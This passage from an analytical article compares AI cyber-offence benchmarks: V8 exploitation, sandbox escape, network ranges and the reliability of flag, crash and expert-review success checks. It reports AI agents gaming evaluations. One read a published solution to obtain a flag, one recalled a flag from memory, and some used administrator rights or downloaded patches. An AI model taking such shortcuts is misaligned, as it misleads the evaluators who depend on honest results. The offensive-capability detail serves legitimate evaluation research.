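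The protected setting still has fewer defences than a deployed browser. The V8 targets run in a stand-alone program, whereas Chrome runs the engine inside an additional sandbox. Some of the V8 flaws are in V8's internal sandbox, which may explain why Mythos Preview kept 45% of its V8 successes but only 23% of its successes on ordinary programs.

### ExploitBench's sixteen steps

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show where an agent got stuck. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the path to an exploit into 16 steps, and a program checks each one. It covers 41 known flaws in V8, using the ordinary release version with its protections on. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the patch, but no proof of concept. It has 300 rounds per run, and each model made three runs per flaw.

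The 16 steps form five groups. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, for which a model reached each group in at least one of its three runs.

| What the model demonstrated | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gained some control of memory inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
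| Reached memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The publicly available models could often trigger a flaw, and several could misuse memory inside the sandbox, but they almost never escaped it. Lee and Brumley doubt that a larger budget would have changed this, because the runs that stalled in the sandbox didn't typically use up their 300 rounds. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (November 2026) still reported the share of runs that escaped the sandbox separately.

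News reports mostly gave the average number of steps completed, which was 9.90 of 16 for Mythos Preview and 5.51 for GPT-5.5. These averages understate the gap that matters to an attacker. Mythos Preview's average is 1.8 times GPT-5.5's, but in the same reports it used 21 flaws to run its own code, while GPT-5.5 used 2. GPT-5.5 earned most of its score on the easier steps.

Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 in runs with "nudges" and 9.55 without them. According to Lee and Brumley, nudges are automatic messages that give no guidance on how to exploit the flaw. They prompt the model to submit what it has after 50 rounds without a submission, to consolidate once it has used three-quarters of its budget, and to continue if it stops early. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026) instead describes the nudges as occasional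 human hints.

Sources disagree about how GPT-5.5 got its 5.51. AppSec Adventures' *ExploitBench* (2026) lists it as a run with Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, while The Decoder attributes it to nudges and gives 4.30 for Codex. Either way, the test conditions probably differed between the two models. Nudges didn't help every model. In Lee and Brumley's runs, GPT-5.5 gained some control of memory with 22 flaws when nudged and 13 when not, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so with only 8 when nudged and 16 when not.

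The real hints were the description and the patch, which every model had. Some patches even include a test that triggers the flaw.

The figure of 21 flaws combines the runs with and without nudges, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), so Mythos Preview had six chances at each flaw. David Brumley told Infosecurity Magazine that the model can exploit a known Chrome flaw about 50% of the time, but its success rate per attempt is lower. Across the 18 flaws it exploited without nudges, the median was two successes in three runs, which suggests that a single run succeeds roughly 30% of the time over all 41 flaws.

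That median also gives a rough correction for ExploitGym. If Mythos Preview repeated about two-thirds of its successes there, it would have lost about 50 of the 157 on a second attempt under the same conditions. The protections would then have reduced its successes from about 105 to 45, a drop of 57% rather than 71%.

A run with Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, so its 123 runs without nudges cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who exploits one of these flaws in the deployed version of V8.

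The same model exploited 18 of 41 V8 flaws (44%) in ExploitBench, but only 17 of 185 (9%) in ExploitGym with protections on. ExploitBench gave the model the patch, three runs and no time limit. The flaws in ExploitBench also come from a public tracker of V8 exploits, so more of them are probably exploitable. A claim that a model "exploits 44% of browser flaws" would need to state all of these conditions.

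Lee and Brumley warn against treating their scores as success rates for real attacks. An attacker also has to deliver the exploit, avoid detection and stay on the machine afterwards, and the victim may be running a slightly different version of the software. Cheng and colleagues compare running code in V8 to taking over only one browser tab. Brumley said in his interview that results on such a heavily audited target may not carry over to a web application.

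These results could be higher or lower elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on 12 smart contracts that attackers had robbed since January 2026, and it exploited every one at least once in eight attempts. But an exploit that works only some of the time may be no use to an attacker who gets a single try. For one V8 flaw, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that nearly always worked, whereas the publicly known ones depended on luck. Seunghyun Lee and another expert had earlier discussed the same plan and dismissed it as too complex.

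These scores date from May 2026, and newer models have scored higher. Penligent, a security company, reports 73.5% for GPT-5.6 on ExploitBench. If that is the share of steps completed, it equals about 11.8 of 16 steps. In OpenAI's Linux run in October, the model also got past a desktop system's usual protections.

### Anthropic's Firefox and OSS-Fuzz tests

Anthropic reported a larger improvement between two of its models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In its Firefox 147 test, a model starts from crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and tries to turn them into a working exploit. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same test, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, and in 29 more attempts it controlled a processor register, a step short of an exploit.

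The figure of 181 counts successful attempts rather than distinct flaws. According to *Firefox 147*, a third party's notes on the system card, the structured version of the test uses 50 categories of crash. A few easily exploited flaws could account for most of the 181 successes, so the count doesn't show what share of Firefox flaws the model can exploit.

The target is Firefox's JavaScript engine running on its own in a container. Anthropic said Opus 4.6's exploits worked only because the test environment left out some of the browser's security features, above all its sandbox, and that Firefox's other defences would have stopped them. Mythos Preview's 181 exploits come from a rerun of that experiment, so they are evidence of a large improvement in one necessary part of a browser attack. An attacker would also need to escape the sandbox to take over a user's computer.

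A second internal test covers many more targets, and the models have to find flaws themselves. Anthropic runs its models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. It grades the worst crash each model can cause on five tiers, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control of what the program does next (tier 5). ExploitBench numbers its tiers in the opposite order. Anthropic says this test shows the same difference between the models.

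Like CyberGym-E2E, this test combines several steps, so a low tier doesn't show which step the model failed at. But the test is closer to what an attacker would do with a new model and a list of popular software, because its targets aren't limited to known flaws.

### From one program to a network

An attacker who controls one program usually wants something elsewhere, such as a company's customer database. AISI tests this kind of attack on ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice. Its main range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as taking sensitive data from a protected internal database, which involves exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

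Unlike a single challenge, a range tests whether a model can sustain a long operation. If one failure ended the attack, an agent with a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps would finish only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time. The agent also has to remember what it has learned, choose where to go next and recover from wrong turns. Mythos Preview solved AISI's expert-level challenges 73% of the time, but in April 2026 it completed the range in only 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 steps. It was still the first model to finish, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

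Results improved within weeks. CyberScoop reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had got stuck in the part of that range made up of ordinary office computers. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while CyberScoop later reports 3. Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close together, since 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%.

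Using more computing power in an attempt also improves performance. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that each doubling of computing power added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off.

However, AISI points out that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. In a company's network, an agent that keeps trying also gives defenders more chances to notice it. If each command had a 1% chance of triggering an alert that a defender acts on, the agent would have only a 13% chance of remaining undetected after 200 commands. The extra computing power that raises scores on the ranges could therefore make a real attack more likely to fail.

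AISI also restarts the range for every attempt, whereas a company that detects one intrusion can change its passwords and disconnect machines before the next one.

Mythos Preview may be able to avoid detection if told to work quietly, even though the lack of a penalty gave it no reason to try. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks that the attacker has already entered. A worrying number of real targets still fit that description, and some may not require an exploit. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a staging copy of its own research platform for configuration mistakes, and found and fixed several real ones.

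### Ranges with defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders. In two scenarios, with 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when it was alone and none against the most effective defence. In a military intelligence scenario, it took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. On a company network, the defender didn't keep the attacker out, but the attacker took three times as long and compromised 45% fewer machines.

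These effects are large, but they may measure repair more than detection. The networks were vulnerable by design and the defenders were allowed to harden the machines, so a defender could win by fixing flaws that the range's builders had left in place. In one of the three arrangements, a single defending agent had full control of every machine. The scoring counted flags and compromised machines, while a real security team would also have to keep the company's services running. The paper has authors from the company behind one of the defending models and from a company that supplies ranges, and both companies have a commercial interest in the approach.

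Detecting the attacker didn't always limit the damage. On the company network, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than the frontier model did, but then failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

*Synthetic APTs* (2026) addresses the missing penalty more directly by measuring stealth. An AI defender watches the logs and network traffic of a simulated network and can block addresses, lock accounts and isolate services. An attacker using Opus 4.6 starts 30 minutes later. The researchers record how long the defender takes to notice the attacker and what gave the attacker away.

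AISI has said it will add monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time response to its ranges. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches individual computers for signs of an attack and can intervene. It is hard to build into a repeatable test. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) explains that leading commercial products now contain AI components that make their own decisions and that outsiders can't inspect. An attacker's score against one of these products may not apply to another, or to the same product after its next update.

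## How success is judged: flags, crashes and false reports

A contestant who submits the notebook website's flag shows the organisers that the flaw is real, that a visitor can reach it and that it is serious. Someone who suspects a flaw in the image library has to show each of these separately.

Production software contains no flag, so evaluators need other ways to judge success. Some evaluators count any crash that a sanitizer reports. CyberGym counts a crash only if the official patch removes it. Companies that use AI to search for new flaws have experts review the AI's reports. All of these checks, including the flag, sometimes accept a failed attempt or reject a successful one.

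| Success check | What it can wrongly accept | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | A flag that the agent found exposed, looked up or remembered | A real flaw that doesn't lead to the flag |
| Sanitizer crash | A crash from the wrong flaw, or one that no attacker could cause | Any flaw that causes no error a sanitizer can detect |
| Crash that disappears after the patch | A crash from the wrong flaw that happens not to recur | A correct proof of concept, if the patched version still crashes for another reason |
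| Expert review | A harmless flaw that the experts overrate | A dangerous flaw that the experts dismiss, and any flaw that nobody reported |

### How agents get the flag

A matching flag shows that the agent obtained the flag, but not how. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges from four public sets, including Cybench. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, read each log to find where the flag first appeared and whether the agent had exploited anything by then. If the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning, a person decided where it had come from.

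The agents recovered 1,056 flags.

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| By an attack that the log shows | 770 | 72.9% |
| By working it out, as a person confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| By reading it where it was exposed | 151 | 14.3% |
| By remembering it or looking it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| By a guess, a leak or unclear means | 3 | 0.3% |

Contamination explains few of the unsupported flags. Most were exposed, for example as readable text inside a program file, so the agent didn't need to attack anything.

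In one Cybench challenge, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the website it was supposed to attack, so it read the flag in the solution published in the organisers' public repository. In a challenge from another set, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it had to analyse, called the challenge well known and wrote out the flag. Both runs counted as solved, although neither challenge could be solved as intended. Faulty test set-ups may therefore explain part of the problem.

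Unsupported flags made up 31.0% of the flags recovered on Cybench, the highest share of the four sets, and 8.6% on CTFTiny, the lowest. The Cybench figure may not apply to Anthropic's near-perfect scores, because Milner and colleagues limited each attempt to $3 and their models recovered the flag in a median of 36% of Cybench runs.

Counting only flags backed by a visible attack lowers each model's score by 17 to 23 percentage points. (The paper reports these as percentages, but its totals fit only if they are points.) It also changes the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between the old and new orders, where 1 would mean no change. This rule is too strict, because it also discards the 115 flags that agents worked out, and some cryptography challenges can be solved by calculation alone. Discarding only the unsupported flags would lower the average score by about 12 points,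 from 76% to 64%.

Evaluators would have to read whole logs to make this correction. Milner and colleagues tried a shortcut, a keyword test on the command that first revealed the flag, but it marked as suspect 28% of the flags backed by an attack and 29% of the unsupported ones. The same command can be proper analysis in one challenge and reveal the flag by luck in another. Even the full method has some error. Security researchers who judged 92 runs without seeing the method's verdicts agreed with 93.5% of its verdicts that a solve was genuine and 86.7% of its verdicts that no attack had been demonstrated.

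### False alarms in a large program

A contestant who wrongly suspects a flaw loses little, because no flag appears and she tries something else. In production software, wrong suspicions accumulate, and their number depends mostly on how much correct code there is.

Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of flawed functions and 2% of sound ones. In 100 challenges, each with nine sound functions and one flawed one, the reviewer flags 80 of the 100 flawed functions and 18 of the 900 sound ones, so about 82% of the reports are right. The large program from the earlier cost example has 20,000 functions, 5 of them flawed. The same reviewer flags 4 of those 5 and about 400 sound ones, so only about 1% of the reports are right.

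In general, if a share b of the functions is flawed, and the reviewer flags flawed functions with probability d and sound ones with probability f, the share of reports that are right (the precision) is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, and only the base rate b has changed. For half of the reports on the large program to be right, the reviewer could wrongly flag only one sound function in 5,000.

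Current models are far from that when they judge code only by reading it. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) gave models 150 functions in C, Java and Python, 78 of them flawed, and asked for a verdict on each. The study covers eight models but lists results for only seven on this test. The last column below, calculated from those results, shows what the same rates would mean in a program with 5 flawed functions in 20,000.

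| Model | Flawed functions found (of 78) | Sound functions wrongly flagged (of 72) | False reports per real flaw in the large program |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 66 | 7 (10%) | about 460 |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 (15%) | about 740 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 20 (28%) | about 1,200 |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 58 | 24 (33%) | about 1,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 (36%) | about 1,600 |
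| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 (43%) | about 1,900 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 33 (46%) | about 2,000 |

Codex 5.3's reports were right 85% of the time on the test, but only about one in 740 would be right in the large program. The real figure would probably be better, because a large program contains many simple functions that nobody would mistake for flawed ones. The sample is also small, and Codex 5.3's true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 26%. Dahiya and colleagues developed the model that came out best, so they have an interest in the ranking. Even so, the false-alarm rate would have to fall roughly a thousandfold before most reports on such a program were right.

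A searcher's reports are more likely to be correct where flaws are common. This may partly explain why OpenAI's agents raised few false alarms in the Linux kernel, where they found one exploitable flaw for every 3,000 lines they searched.

### Running a proof of concept

The agents in OpenAI's search had another advantage over a model that only reads, because they could run the program and try to trigger each flaw. Suppose an agent does this for all 404 reports on the large program and triggers three of the four real flaws. It triggers none of the 400 false ones, because there is nothing to trigger, so the three reports that remain are all right. If one false report in a hundred led to an irrelevant crash, seven reports would remain and three of them (43%) would be right, compared with 1% of the original 404.

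Checking the reports by trying to cause crashes loses one flaw and costs more. Reading the program cost $1,000, at $0.05 per function. If each attempt at a crash costs $5, checking the reports costs another $2,020. A human expert who needed an hour for each report would take ten weeks to check them all.

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic report that Opus 4.6 sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs, all of them real. Their FFmpeg search with Mythos Preview had also produced no false positives. They credit the sanitizer for this, and say they concentrated on memory errors partly because these are easy to check. The low rate of false reports therefore comes partly from their choice of flaws to look for. Epoch AI thinks that fewer false reports may be a large part of Mythos Preview's advantage in finding bugs, and that this is partly because it is good at writing exploits, which it can use to test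 whether a suspected bug is real.

A crash does not show how serious a flaw is. The sanitizer check confirmed the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw, but the flaw lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues expect it would be hard to turn into an exploit.

### Whether the crash comes from the right flaw

In benchmarks of known flaws, an agent given a description of one flaw may crash the program through a different one, and the evaluator has to decide whether that counts as a success.

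CyberGym scores depend considerably on which crashes count. Mythos Preview scored 83% under the benchmark's rule, which requires the agent to use the flaw described in the task. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic reports that frontier models crash the program in at least 95% of tasks when any crash counts. Epoch AI also found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as the highest possible score. It suspects that the real ceiling is lower because the instructions don't make the rule clear. If so, much of the gap between 83% and 100% reflects confusion about the task, and CyberGym can no longer measure progress among the best models.

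The highest possible score on ExploitGym is also below 100%. Its developers told Epoch AI that roughly 60% to 70% of its flaws could let an attacker run code with the protections off. If the figure is 65%, Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 27% of the exploitable flaws, compared with 17.5% of the whole set.

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often simple rules for judging success go wrong. The benchmark contains 344 past flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and SpiderMonkey (Firefox's JavaScript engine). The agent is told which source files to examine, what class of flaw to look for and what kind of error to expect, and has 90 minutes to write an input that triggers the flaw. The strongest agent, which used GPT-5.5, solved 58% of the tasks.

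The graders run each input on three versions of the program: one from before the patch, one with only the patch added, and the latest release. An AI judge then reads the three outputs and decides whether the intended flaw caused the crash. To find the correct answers, Lee and colleagues inspected every input the judge had accepted and every rejected one that had crashed the pre-patch version. The table adds up their results for all six agents, which had 464 genuine successes in total.

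| Rule | Successes credited | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash before the patch | 581 | 117 | 0 |
| Crash before the patch, none after it | 289 | 29 | 204 |
| Three versions and an AI judge | 455 | 4 | 13 |

Counting any crash as a success raises weaker agents' scores the most. On V8, it raises GPT-5.5's score from 49 to 58 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 23 to 42. The patch rule cuts GPT-5.5's score to 18 and Claude Opus 4.6's to 17, so the two models look almost equal despite the roughly twofold difference in their original scores.

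The patch rule rejects a correct input if the patched program still crashes. In one Linux task, the input triggered the right error in the old version and had no effect on the latest release, but it crashed the patched version between them because of a related, unfixed flaw. Lee and colleagues also required the patched program to finish normally, so an ordinary error message counted as a failure. CyberGym checks only for a sanitizer report, so such a message would not count as a failure there, and its rule probably rejects fewer correct answers than the 204 in the table.

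The AI judge's measured accuracy may be slightly too high, because the people who set the correct answers were reviewing its verdicts. All of its errors were on the Linux kernel. For the browser engines, the crash reports gave the exact file and line.

The third version, the latest release, can also reveal possible zero-days, because a crash there can't come from a flaw that maintainers have already fixed. Lee and colleagues found two previously unknown V8 flaws this way, and Google paid $20,000 for one of them. Agents also strayed from the flaws they were assigned in OpenAI's kernel search and from those listed in CyberGym-E2E.

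Even a crash from the right flaw may not be one that an attacker could cause. An ordinary user can trigger 98 of the 137 Linux flaws in SEC-bench Pro, but an earlier version of the test ran every input with administrator rights. When Lee and colleagues repeated GPT-5.5's 73 successes on those 98 flaws from an ordinary account, 49 failed, as did 43 of GPT-5.4's 46. Yet GPT-5.5 solved 78 of the 98 in the final version, which requires an ordinary account. It seems to have been capable of the harder task all along, and to have used administrator rights because they were available.

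A crash doesn't show where the agent got the input that caused it. When agents had internet access, some downloaded the patch or the original proof of concept. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the Linux tasks with internet access and 106 in the final offline runs, though the grading had also changed.

### Flaws that cause no crash

The notebook website never crashes. It answers a request for note 0 like any other, and a sanitizer has no information about who owns which note. Banking software that accepts a transfer of minus £100, and so takes money from the recipient, wouldn't crash or trigger a sanitizer either. A success check can detect flaws like these only if it specifies what the program should forbid.

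Evaluators can build part of that knowledge into a test. Dahiya and colleagues log in as two users and try to fetch one user's data from the other's account. They count the flaw as confirmed only if the response contains the victim's data, a comparison response doesn't, and the page isn't generic. For flaws in business rules, they compare the accounts' state before and after.

They tried this on five web applications they had built, which contained 118 flaws in total. When fixed rules of this kind decided which findings counted, their system confirmed 68 of the flaws. A version in which the language model judged its own findings confirmed 83, though it also had more tools. The paper doesn't say how many false reports that version made with the same model, but when Gemini 3.1 Pro did the judging, it reported 48 real flaws and 45 false ones.

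Dahiya and colleagues write that their fixed rules can't produce false positives, but in their introduction they give a false positive rate of "<20%" for the same system. Some errors are to be expected. For example, two employees may both have permission to read a shared document, and comparing the responses they get won't show whether the company intended that, so someone who knows the application has to decide.

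### What experts make of the reports

The project behind curl had to make decisions of this kind in May 2026. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes what happened when someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the results. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one of them, of low severity. Three were false positives, because they described behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about, and the team considered the other one an ordinary bug. (Epoch AI counts four false positives, which leaves out this distinction.)

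The report called a finding "confirmed" when the model had read the relevant code a second time. It found no memory errors in curl, so a sanitizer couldn't have settled whether the findings were real. The three false positives depended on what curl's documentation promises its users.

One success in five is too small a sample to estimate the model's precision well, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. Curl was also an unusually hard target, because other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, leaving fewer bugs to find. Mythos Preview did better with ordinary bugs, describing about twenty with hardly any false positives. On this code, it was therefore better at recognising mistakes than at judging whether they mattered for security.

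Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing, although he thinks AI tools in general find far more flaws than older code analysers did. Another AI bug-finding effort on curl had a similar weakness. Of its 45 findings, 41 identified real problems, but Stenberg calls them trivial and says no user had ever run into them.

Anthropic's own figures are more favourable. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues had security contractors review 198 of Mythos Preview's reports. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. These figures measure agreement on severity, and the article doesn't give the number of reports the contractors rejected as false.

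A larger review a few weeks later found the model's severity ratings less accurate. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers 1,752 findings in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. Six outside security firms checked most of them, and Anthropic checked the rest. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. Nearly a third of the real flaws were therefore less serious than the model had rated them, which is hard to reconcile with the 89% exact agreement in April. The April sample was much smaller and may have contained more memory errors, whose effects are easier to judge.

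Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate from the reviewed findings to all 6,202 that the model had rated high or critical, and estimated that nearly 3,900 of them are that severe. This assumes that reviewers would confirm the unreviewed findings at the same rate. If the reviewers began with the most convincing reports, the true number is lower.

Outsiders can't yet check most of this. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks readers to trust it, and that maintainers have patched almost none of the flaws. By 22 May, they had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had disclosed to them. Anthropic replies that the usual 90 days for a repair had not yet passed, and that publishing details of unpatched flaws would endanger users. Both points are reasonable, but readers still have only Anthropic's word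 for the totals.

Expert review is also slow. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports, while others asked for unreviewed reports, and Anthropic sent them 1,129. Experts can be wrong, too, as with the PHP flaw that the project left unrepaired for two years because nobody could see how to exploit it.

Reviewers see only what a model has reported, so they can measure its precision but not its recall. While Stenberg was drafting his article about the single flaw in curl, other researchers sent him more suspected problems that the scan had not listed.

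## Whether challenge scores predict results on real software

A challenge score matters mainly for what it predicts about production software, even when evaluators judge every attempt correctly. It might predict the success rate, so that a model that solves 80% of challenges also exploits about 80% of real flaws. It might predict only a ranking, so that the model that does better on challenges also does better on real software. Training offers another way to look for a connection, because practising on challenges should improve a model's real work if both need the same skills.

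### How far scores fall

In May 2026, Dahiya and colleagues wrote that performance drops by a factor of 3.5 to 6 when models move from capture-the-flag challenges to exploiting real CVEs. They cite the CVE-Bench paper, but its main text doesn't contain that figure. In that paper, Zhu and colleagues ran their agents on the benchmark's 40 flaws and report no runs on capture-the-flag challenges.

Results from two papers, taken together, do show a drop of about that size. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench challenges using Cybench's agent software. With the same software and a description of each flaw, it exploited only 2.5% of the flaws in CVE-Bench, although CVE-Bench allowed twice as many rounds and five attempts instead of one. But those percentages amount to only five challenges and one flaw, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. With better agent software,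 GPT-4o probably exploited 12.5% of the CVE-Bench flaws, the same rate as on Cybench. Zhu and colleagues think Cybench's agent suits focused tasks with a clear target, while a web application requires a lot of exploring.

The table lists models that have scores on both challenges and real software. The real flaws used in these tests were all already known, so none of the scores measures success on software that may contain no flaw.

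| Model | Challenges | Known flaws in real software | First score divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Cybench's agent | 12.5%, Cybench (2024) | 2.5%, CVE-Bench with a description (2025) | 5.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.0%, Cybench (2025) | 11.9%, CyberGym (2025) | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.5%, NYU CTF Bench (2026) | 13.0%, CVE-Bench without a description (2026) | 1.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 30.4%, NYU CTF Bench (2026) | 18.3%, CVE-Bench without a description (2026) | 1.7 |
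| MiniMax-M2.5 | 17.7%, NYU CTF Bench (2026) | 13.4%, CVE-Bench without a description (2026) | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.5%, NYU CTF Bench (2026) | 14.7%, CVE-Bench without a description (2026) | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89%, Cybench (2026) | 51%, CyberGym (2026) | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%, Cybench (2026) | 67%, CyberGym (2026) | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%, Cybench (2026) | 1.7%, ExploitGym, protections off (2026) | 60 |
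| Claude Mythos Preview | 100%, Cybench (2026) | 83%, CyberGym (2026) | 1.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100%, Cybench (2026) | 17.5%, ExploitGym, protections off (2026) | 5.7 |

The four rows for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B are the best evidence, because *CyberEvolver* ran the same simple agent on both tests and averaged 16 attempts per task. NYU CTF Bench has 200 challenges from a university-level contest. The largest drop in score from challenges to real flaws was a factor of 1.7. When the agent also received a description of the flaw, the factors ranged from 0.9 to 1.2, and two of the four models did slightly better on real flaws than on challenges.

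For most of the other models, different groups ran the two tests with different agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Cybench score comes from *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which also reports that the model solved 86.8% of a set of challenges for high-school pupils and 18.2% of NYU CTF Bench. The model scored 11.9% on CyberGym. Its score on the high-school set was 7.3 times as high, its Cybench score 2.5 times and its NYU CTF Bench score 1.5 times, so the size of the drop depends on which challenges are used for comparison.

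The choice of real-software test matters even more. For Opus 4.6, the factor between its challenge score and its success rate on real software is 1.5 with CyberGym and 60 with ExploitGym. ExploitGym requires taking control of a program rather than just crashing it, and some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit. No single factor converts a challenge score into a success rate on real software, and the claimed range of 3.5 to 6 is one of many results that different choices of benchmarks could produce.

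Scores also drop from one kind of security test to another, even when neither involves production software. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* that models answered about 70% of security questions correctly but succeeded only 20% to 40% of the time in contests where they had to defend their own machines while attacking others, and 22% of the time on challenges involving robots. They write that they "cannot yet guarantee" that current benchmarks reflect the demands of real security jobs.

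A cleaner experiment would keep the flaws the same and change only how much the task resembles real work. The security companies Irregular and Wiz came close to this in mid to late 2025, with ten web challenges modelled on real incidents. Together, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved nine of the ten, according to SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges*. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that the agents were highly proficient at directed tasks but did less well with a more realistic, less directed approach. Ten challenges are too few to measure the size of that effect, but it is what one would expect if challenges are easier partly because they tell the solver what to target.

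### Whether the better model stays better

Models' ranking on challenges could carry over to real software even if their percentages don't. But rankings shift somewhat between any two tests, including two sets of challenges. In the runs by Zhuo and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on Cybench (27.5% to 17.5%) but lower on NYU CTF Bench (6.2% to 14.1%).

In *CyberEvolver*, only the largest difference between models carried over from NYU CTF Bench to CVE-Bench. Kimi-K2.5 was well ahead on NYU CTF Bench and also came first on CVE-Bench, with and without descriptions. MiniMax-M2.5 came second on NYU CTF Bench but last on CVE-Bench with descriptions. It was only about one percentage point behind the next two models there, so its last place means little.

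Newer models do better at almost everything, so comparing several generations of models makes rankings look more reliable than they are. On both Cybench and CyberGym, Anthropic's models rank, from lowest to highest, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, but these four would probably finish in a similar order on a mathematics exam. Predicting the order of two models released at about the same time is harder and more useful.

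Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were such a pair, and observers disagreed about which was better. To settle the question, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index in June 2026. The method adapts its index of general AI capability. An index of this kind usually gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores under a rule such as

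expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

This lets us compare models that have taken different tests. It also explains why models with very different abilities can get similar scores on an easy benchmark. Suppose two models have abilities of 4 and 5, and a is 1. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 0, they would score 98.2% and 99.3%, a gap of less than half a challenge in a set of 40. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 5, they would score 27% and 50%.

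Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored about one percentage point apart on CyberGym, which is nearly saturated, but on ExploitGym with protections on, Mythos Preview exploited more than twice as many flaws as GPT-5.5. Early comparisons relied on benchmarks like CyberGym because ExploitGym and ExploitBench didn't exist yet.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap slightly, but both include the same uncertainty about the trend, so the difference between the models may be clearer than the overlap suggests.

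Very little of this result comes from capture-the-flag challenges. Of the fifteen entries in the index, four are collections of these challenges, three are simulated networks and five use real flaws. Of the other three, one tests writing commands, one tests detecting attacks, and one is a security company's private set of web exploits. Epoch AI attributes much of Mythos Preview's lead to ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and SCONE-Bench (the set of robbed smart contracts), none of which is a collection of capture-the-flag challenges.

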